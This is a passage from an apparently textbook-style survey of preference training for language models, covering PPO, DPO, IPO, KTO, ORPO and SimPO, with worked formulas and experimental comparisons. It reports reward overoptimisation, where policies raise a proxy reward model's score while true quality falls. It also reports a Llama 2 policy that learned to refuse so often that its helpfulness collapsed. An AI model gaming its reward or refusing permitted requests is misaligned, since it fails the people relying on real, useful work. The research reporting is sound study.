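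However, whether to drop the value model is still an open question. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often beat versions of PPO that relied heavily on the value model and matched those that relied on it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Given the extra compute it requires, a value model was worth using when the compute budget was small, but less so when it was large.

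*EVPO* (2026) offers a way to tell during training whether a value model is helping. It found that a value model helps when its estimates predict rewards better than a constant guess would, and hurts when they predict worse.

Most of this recent evidence comes from mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. It may not carry over to training on a reward model's scores for chat replies.

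### Reward overoptimisation

Dropping the value model reduces the compute needed for training but does not fix errors in the reward model. Every method in this section raises the reward model's score, whether or not the replies improve. Past a certain point, the replies get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, used PPO to train policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

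At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the change in gold score closely followed

d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. To see the shape, set a to 1 and b to 0.5. The gold score then peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. By a KL divergence of about 55 the whole gain has gone, and further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

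Some loss is unavoidable with any noisy measure. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random error, and both vary by the same amount. On average, half the advantage of replies chosen for a high proxy score will then come from quality and half from errors in their favour. If quality and the errors are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of quality on average, so the errors only slow improvement. The gold score actually fell, so the proxies' errors must have been worse than this kind of random noise. Training may have led the policy towards unusual replies, where the proxies were badly wrong.

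Developers can't see this in an ordinary training curve, because the logged reward rises steadily before and after quality peaks, and the KL divergence usually does too. The collapse of plain PPO on coding was much easier to notice because the models solved fewer problems. To find when quality peaks, developers have to save copies of the policy during training and have people, or a reward model not used in training, judge their replies.

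Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but did not overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More surprisingly, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it at the same distance from the starting model, but no higher gold scores. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, limiting only how far the policy moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Their gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers.

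How far can training safely go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons, M. If K is the KL divergence that developers allow, their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(ln M, K) )

Allowing much less divergence than ln M wastes some of the data, and allowing much more risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm, progress requires many more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

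In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people, the best achievable gain followed this pattern closely, and only a little less closely when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted replies from a fixed model according to the proxy's scores rather than training policies, so nobody yet knows whether PPO follows the same law.

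None of these experiments measured harm separately. The gold scores represent people's general preferences, and the average score can rise while a few replies become more dangerous.

Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO on data from the Safe RLHF project. The labels favoured the more helpful reply if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Automatic evaluation models rated 99.5% of the trained model's replies safe. The researchers then removed every pair in which both replies were safe or both were unsafe. The remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, so refusing was a reliable way to score well. The new policy often declined to answer, and its helpfulness score fell from 1.69 to −8.04. The share of replies rated safe also fell, to 94.9%.

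Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also described DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

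## Training directly on comparisons with DPO and related methods

PPO-based RLHF first fits a reward model, then trains a policy to score well on it. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged the two stages by using the exact mathematical solution to the second. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss, much as one would train a reward model.

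The DPO paper came out in May 2023. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools, and that most "aligned" models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until about that autumn.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as PPO, the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over the policy's replies. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

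ln [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The average of this is almost a KL divergence. It compares the policy with the reference model's probabilities after multiplying each one by e^(r/β), which is larger for replies with higher rewards. The multiplied numbers don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities, but dividing them by their sum, Z(x), fixes that. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so bringing it in does not change which policy is best. And because a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, the best policy must be

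π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The multipliers, exp(reward/β), are e² (about 7.39) and 1, so the weighted values are 3.69 and 0.5. Their sum, Z, is 4.19, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If β were 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model would be weaker, and the first reply's probability would be above 0.9999.

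For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

In the example, the first term is 0.28 for one reply and −0.72 for the other. Adding β ln Z, which is 0.72, to each gives back the rewards of 1 and 0.

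The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. Writing y_w for the preferred reply and y_l for the rejected one, the difference is

margin = β ln [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

and the DPO loss for the pair is

loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) ]

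This is the same loss used to train a reward model, with β times the log probability ratio in place of each score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowers that of the rejected reply by 8, with β at 0.1, the margin is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred reply had fallen by 2 and that of the rejected reply by 12, so the loss can fall even while the preferred reply becomes less likely.

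Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β × w × [ gradient of ln π(y_w | x) − gradient of ln π(y_l | x) ], where w = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.27 when it is 1, and 0.73 when it is −1, so pairs the model ranks in the wrong order have more influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

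They also proved that log ratios can represent every set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can represent with scores. If the reference model gives every reply a probability above zero, every reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant is added to the reward of every reply to the prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy.

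### What DPO removes and what it still assumes

A DPO step needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two existing replies. It uses no separate reward model or value model, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training. DPO therefore keeps two models in memory and trains only one of them, while PPO typically keeps four.

DPO also has no separate KL penalty, and β limits drift from the reference model indirectly. PPO measures how far the policy has moved on each newly sampled reply and penalizes the movement. DPO doesn't measure this and instead trains toward a solution that the dataset and β determine in advance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that the limit on drift holds only at that solution, not before training reaches it.

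DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which has difficulty with circular preferences and divided judges. It also relies on the dataset covering the replies that the policy might learn to write. Suppose one judge prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged a third reply, C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, any policy that keeps them equal has the lowest possible DPO loss. That includes a policy that gives A and B 0.5 each, and one that gives them 0.01 each and C 0.98. The RLHF objective would penalise the second policy for straying from the reference model, but the DPO loss is the same for both, even if C is dangerous.

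Ideally, the reference model is the SFT model that wrote the replies in the dataset. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning another model on the preferred replies, so that the data are at least typical of what it would write. In *KTO*, which introduced a rival method, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent entire conversations.

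A reference model's tendency to produce the less preferred response can also survive training. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. If the reference model was 100 times likelier to produce B, the trained policy will still produce B more often than A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The problem follows from the KL-penalised objective, so a perfectly optimised RLHF policy would have it too.

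### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first, GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained for each amount of KL divergence. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores turned each set of four into six preference pairs. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Both methods aim at the same objective, so PPO must have fallen well short of the best policy in these runs.

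The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. At higher temperatures, PPO's results could fall to those of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

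The researchers also asked people to compare summaries, and they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did until the researchers prompted it to consider conciseness. With that prompt, its choices matched people's in 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

For the third task, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dataset. Judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies improved on the dataset's preferred replies. It did about as well as generating 128 replies and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers used this 128-reply method as a rough stand-in for PPO, because they could not get a publicly available PPO model trained on HH to do better than the base Pythia model. The experiment therefore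 did not compare DPO with PPO directly.

The experiments that made DPO popular are evidence only about usefulness. HH includes comparisons about harm, but GPT-4 judged the replies on helpfulness. Rafailov and colleagues did not try to attack the trained model or count how often it complied with dangerous requests.

### IPO: dropping the Bradley–Terry model

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in DPO that comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose judges always prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a certain preference only if the reward gap is infinite, so DPO can always reduce its loss by widening the gap. The policy that minimizes the loss gives B a probability of zero, however large β is.

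Pairs in real data often look unanimous because they have only one recorded judgement, even if only 80% of people would agree with it. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, which keeps the scores finite. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's reply to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. DPO and RLHF in effect maximise the logarithm of the odds instead, so an increase from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some force in IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which builds one of its training methods on IPO, similarly explains that DPO's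 implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty.

The resulting loss is simple. If the gap is the DPO margin before multiplying by β, then

loss = ( gap − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The two losses then behave quite differently as the gap grows:

| Gap | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2,025 |

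IPO pulls the policy back once the gap passes the target, whereas DPO goes on rewarding a wider gap indefinitely.

IPO's drawback is that every pair has the same target gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs that differ only slightly and weakens it for pairs where one reply is much better. A reply rejected for a clumsy phrase and one rejected for a dangerous instruction would both have a target gap of 5. IPO also limits only the gap between the two replies, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, so the probabilities of both replies can still move far from their values under the reference model. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on small artificial problems, not on language models.

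### KTO: dropping the pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues asked whether preference training needs comparisons. They ran a simplified offline version of PPO that gave every preferred reply a reward of +1 and every rejected reply −1, with no learned reward model. This method did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

Their own method, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), needs only single replies with a label of good or bad, which are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons. It takes its name from two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point z is an estimate of how far the whole policy has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. If s is the reply's log probability ratio minus z, then

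loss for a good reply = λ_good / (1 + e^(βs))

loss for a bad reply = λ_bad / (1 + e^(−βs))

where λ_good and λ_bad are weights, normally 1. Take β at 0.1 and z at 0. Both losses start at 0.5. Raising a good reply's log-probability by 2 reduces its loss to 0.45, and lowering a bad reply's by 8 reduces its loss to 0.31. If the policy made the good reply likelier through some crude change that also took it far from the reference model, z would rise too and cancel the benefit.

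KTO's loss flattens out at both extremes, so examples that the policy already gets very right or very wrong have little effect on training. DPO gives the very wrong ones the most weight. Giving them little weight helps if they are mislabelled, but it can also mean learning little from difficult, important examples. For example, if other training had made a dangerous reply much more likely, KTO might do little to reverse it.

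In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO after SFT was competitive with DPO after SFT, even though KTO used the same pairs split into separate replies. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama, KTO still outperformed DPO when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. In another test, which used only one reply per prompt, the KTO model beat the dataset's replies 63% of the time and the DPO model beat them 60% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

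Weighting good and bad examples differently may be useful for safety. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when good examples carried between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. They suggest giving bad examples more weight in tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding the worst replies matters most.

### ORPO and SimPO: dropping the reference model

*ORPO* (2024) removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. The method, odds ratio preference optimisation, adds two losses together:

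loss = SFT loss on the preferred reply + λ × odds-ratio loss

The odds of a reply are its probability divided by one minus that probability. The second loss, weighted by λ, falls as the odds of the preferred reply rise relative to those of the rejected one. The SFT loss keeps raising the preferred reply's probability, which plain DPO does not guarantee.

In the paper's experiments, a reward model rated ORPO's replies higher than those from SFT and RLHF at every model size, and ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size. In tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, ORPO scored lower than DPO on the mathematics problems (36.5% against 40.0%) but higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (47.5% against 44.1%). However, they started ORPO from a model that had already had SFT, which is not how its designers intended it to be used.

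*SimPO* (2024), or simple preference optimisation, keeps the SFT stage but drops the reference model from the loss. It was designed to fix a mismatch in DPO, which scores a reply by how much training has changed its probability, although the policy generates text according to the probability itself. Suppose the reference model gives a good reply a log-probability of −50 and a bad one −20, and training changes these to −45 and −25. DPO's implicit reward now favours the good reply, but the policy is still hundreds of millions of times more likely to write the bad one.

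SimPO scores a reply by its average log-probability per token instead. If |y| is the number of tokens, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l | x) − γ )

where σ is the logistic function and γ is a margin by which the preferred reply should win. Averaging matters because a reply's total log-probability falls with every extra token, which would otherwise put long replies at a disadvantage. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) says that SimPO's ranking of replies therefore matches the likelihoods used in generation, while DPO's often doesn't.

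Dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This somewhat overstates the advantage, since *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO could use just as little memory if developers computed the reference model's probabilities separately, although this was not standard practice. The *Guide* also warns that the policy can drift or collapse more easily without a reference model, and that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. Drift could be a particular concern if the SFT model already refuses dangerous requests, since nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to that behaviour.

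None of these four methods fully replaced DPO. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, kept the standard DPO loss to isolate the effect of choosing different pairs. All four also learn from an overall judgment of each reply, so they pick up whatever mix of helpfulness and harmlessness the labels contain. SafeDPO, a later variant, however, adds separate safety labels.

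### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues saw performance drop slightly late in their dialogue training and asked whether overoptimisation might be the cause.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studied this question using the Reddit summaries. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it reaches 1. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

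With all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β was small, the summaries were best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, as Azar and colleagues had predicted, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimisation. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted these results about as well as the formula from Gao and colleagues.

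For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred reply had any clear relationship with the win rate. Developers using DPO therefore have to generate replies and judge them to know when to stop training, just as they do with PPO.

Length explains part of the decline. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to the reference model, relied more on length as a sign of quality. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

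The researchers think the main cause is that, as in the example with replies A, B and C, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some of them favour replies that nobody judged. They tested this with a small neural network that chose among three actions at each step. After SFT on the preferred sequence, they trained it on a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

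Win rates on summaries don't show whether those unjudged replies are harmful. Researchers are still working on preventing the problem, as in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026).

### Iterative and online DPO

One remedy is to collect judgements on the current policy's replies. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new replies, people or a model compare them, and developers run DPO on the new pairs, then repeat the cycle. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which studies how to choose pairs for this kind of training, uses DPO by default because it is stable. Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training.

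If the policy has drifted towards a strange or dangerous reply, it will now probably produce that reply, and a judge can reject it. This helps reduce harm only if the new prompts include dangerous requests, and few did in the later rounds of HH.

Developers also have to choose which reference model to use in each round. Keeping the original limits the total drift. Replacing it with the latest policy gives each round a new baseline, but small changes can then add up over many rounds.

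*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a compromise called HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). HyPO applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and adds an explicit KL penalty, computed on replies that the policy generates during training. It needs no new judgements, because the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give those replies. The penalty would count against the policy that gave C a probability of 0.98 if the reference model gave C a low probability.

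A lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate, even with fresh replies and exact knowledge of people's preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example of this with three replies. The mismatch can occur because the formula inside the loss matches people's preferences only once the policy has reached its optimum.

Online training can also use other losses. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method from game theory. Such methods look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy exists even when people prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three preferences were equally strong, the policy would give each reply a third of the time.

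Iterative and online DPO lose much of DPO's appeal, because the policy once again has to generate text during training and a person or model has to judge it. If a reward model does the judging, its errors also return, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

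## Choosing between PPO and offline methods

Generating fresh replies during training makes DPO more expensive, so developers need to know how much they lose by using a fixed dataset. In early 2024 the evidence conflicted. ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while many of the models leading academic benchmarks had been trained with DPO. Xu and colleagues asked whether DPO was the better method or whether academic groups had been running PPO badly. They and two other groups published comparisons that year. The models they used are now several generations old, but the results are still worth reading closely because they cover safety as well as usefulness.

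### A theorem about unseen replies

Xu and colleagues proved that DPO's solutions include all of PPO's and some others. They define a PPO solution as the best possible policy for a reward model that fits the comparisons as closely as any can. Such a policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's score, up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy minimizes the DPO loss and is also a DPO solution.

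One example used to show that DPO has extra solutions has a prompt with three possible replies and a dataset with one comparison, in which reply 1 beats reply 2.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives replies 1 and 2 the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b is zero, no matter how much probability the policy gives reply 3. PPO can't give reply 3 any probability, because the reference model gives it zero probability and the KL penalty would be infinite.

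But the example depends on that zero, and a real language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gives reply 3 a probability of 0.0001, and β is 0.1. Reply 3 appears in no comparison, so the data don't determine its score. If the reward model scores it about 1.07 points above reply 1, the best policy for that reward model will favour reply 3 over reply 1 by nine to one, just as in the bad DPO solution. In general, when the reference model gives every reply some probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for a reward model that fits the data, namely its own implicit reward, so PPO and DPO have the same solutions.

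So the theorem does not show that PPO is safer for real models, though the two methods may still tend to find different solutions. PPO learns only from replies it samples, and it would rarely sample one with a probability of 0.0001. If the policy drifted towards such replies, the KL penalty would increase, a check that DPO lacks.

Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight replies. Both the reward model and the DPO policy overrated some replies that were missing from the comparisons, and DPO raised the probability of one group of them from 0.11 to 0.23. Although PPO trained on the faulty reward model, it kept them unlikely and found the best policy. This is a toy problem, but the result agrees with the earlier experiment in which DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

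### Safety results on Llama 2

Xu and colleagues ran a realistic test with the Safe RLHF comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Their first SFT model, trained on Alpaca's general instructions, gave safe replies 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4%, and PPO to 99.5%.

The researchers suspected that DPO did poorly because the Alpaca model would seldom write replies like those in the preference dataset. They therefore gave the model further SFT on the dataset's safe replies and ran both methods again. DPO's safety rate rose to 71.8%. PPO's hardly changed, at 99.6%, but its helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 4.47, where zero means as helpful as Beaver, a model that the Safe RLHF project released. This is the paper's fairest comparison of the two methods, and PPO did much better on both safety and helpfulness.

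They next removed pairs in which both replies were unsafe, and then also pairs in which both were safe. In the table, the DPO results include the extra SFT, but the first PPO row does not.

| Comparisons used | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 1.69 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Both-unsafe pairs removed | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Both-safe pairs removed as well | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

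In their main results, Xu and colleagues compare DPO's 95.8% with PPO's 99.5%, but those figures come from different training data. On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was slightly safer than PPO and much more helpful, because PPO had learned to refuse so often. DPO needed data in which safety was the only thing to learn, which made it less helpful, whereas PPO could learn from the mixed data and do well on both safety and helpfulness.

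Training on fresh replies also made DPO as safe as PPO. With a learned reward model as the judge, iterative DPO had a safety rate of 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after three. Its helpfulness score stayed around −3, however, far below PPO's.

The scoring may favour PPO. The models that scored safety and helpfulness came from the dataset's creators and were not used to train the policies, but PPO's reward model was trained on data from the same project, so PPO may have learned some of the scorers' errors. Counting refusals as safe also inflates every method's safety rate, so a model with a 99.9% safety rate can still be of little use. None of these tests involved someone deliberately trying to get around the training.

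The gap between PPO and DPO was smaller on ordinary chat. GPT-4 compared their replies to 100 prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset and rated PPO's better on 42, DPO's better on 30, and the rest as ties. That difference could be due to chance with only 100 prompts, although human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%. They preferred PPO to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

The mismatch problem was worst in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. After DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%. On the APPS problems, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 12.8% with prior SFT on similar programs and 0.24% without it. For PPO, the figures were 15.1%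 and 13.8%.

### The choice of data mattered more

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the data much more widely. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a Llama 2 model already trained with SFT, and scored each trained version on 11 benchmarks covering six kinds of skill. Their safety score combined ToxiGen, whose prompts are designed to elicit hateful text about minority groups, with XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that look dangerous.

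They first ran DPO on 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. The average score over all skills ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. UltraFeedback did best, scoring 61.0 when the preferred reply was the one with the higher average over GPT-4's four separate scores and 60.3 when it was the one with the higher overall score. Larger datasets did not always do better. HelpSteer, which also rates each reply on several aspects, did as well with 9,270 comparisons as HH did with 158,530.

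Training on 12 of the 14 datasets left the safety score between 89.5 and 93.1, close to the SFT model's 91.8. The exceptions were two sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Training on the 2023 votes cut the safety score to 67.3, and the 2024 votes cut it to 58.1. Both sets also raised the score for following instructions from 44.2 to about 51.

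Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena visitors generally prefer more toxic replies. Visitors may simply have voted against refusals, which could produce a similar fall. Either way, DPO worked as intended, and the problem was the preferences expressed in the comparison data.

The researchers then trained with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. PPO's reward model learned from exactly the comparisons that DPO used. Averaged over all skills, PPO came out 0.7 points ahead, with its largest gains in coding (2.9 points) and a loss of 2.5 points in truthfulness. It also appeared to be 2.3 points ahead on safety, but the separate results give a different impression:

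| Dataset | DPO safety | PPO safety | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, and even there PPO left the model 12.4 points less safe than before. PPO limited the damage from bad comparisons, perhaps because the KL penalty kept the policy closer to an SFT model that was already fairly safe. On the other four datasets, the difference averages −0.2 points, so the choice of algorithm made almost no difference to safety.

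The choice of data also affected overall quality more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across these five datasets, while the largest gap between DPO and PPO on any one of them was 1.2 points.

Developers can also improve other parts of PPO, such as the reward model, though the results were modest. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mix of comparisons raised its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with it was slightly worse, so choosing the reward model by its test score would have been a mistake here.

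PPO's ability to learn from prompts that nobody has labelled is more useful. Ivison and colleagues used PPO with the GSM8K training questions and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and raised accuracy on the test questions from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not improve the overall average.

The same study repeated the comparison on the newer Llama 3 8B, where PPO averaged 64.9 and DPO 64.1. On safety, PPO scored 91.4 and DPO 91.7, both slightly below the SFT model's 92.8.

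### Why fresh replies help

It is hard to explain why PPO should do better than DPO. Its reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and its fresh replies come from the policy itself, so neither adds information about what people want. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO end with the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. For PPO to do better, some feature of real training must break this equivalence.

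Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the cause of this gap by elimination in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that only the source of the replies differed. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges, and most of the policies had 770 million parameters. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. They had tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so careless tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

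Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it uses more varied replies. They saved everything an online run had generated, shuffled it, and trained an offline policy on it. This helped little, except on Chatbot Arena data, where it closed much of the gap between offline and online training. Performance fell when the data was shuffled thoroughly, but not when it was shuffled lightly. It seems to matter that the policy trains on replies close to what it would write at that point in training.

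Offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model when both replies in every pair came from a policy that had finished online training, even though that policy wrote very good replies. It worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the SFT model. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as policies got larger.

They also found that a policy's skill at judging replies is a poor predictor of its skill at writing them. Policies trained offline picked the preferred reply in 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. Those trained online picked it less than half the time but wrote better replies. This is another reason not to judge a DPO run by its accuracy on preference pairs.

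Tang and colleagues concluded that online training does better because it samples from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why the new samples help, since their labels all come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. They also doubt that DPO's weaker constraint to stay near the reference model, which Xu and colleagues emphasised, accounts for the whole gap. In their own experiments on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models, they used the DPO loss with the same penalty for both online and offline training. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair. Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

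Another theory is that extra samples make a good policy easier to find, as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier even when they add no information. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries and the reward model ranked them, but it made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. Checking a path through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A reward model only has to learn to judge, and reinforcement learning then searches among policies that are best by some simple standard. DPO has to learn to produce good outputs directly from the comparisons, so it needs more of them.

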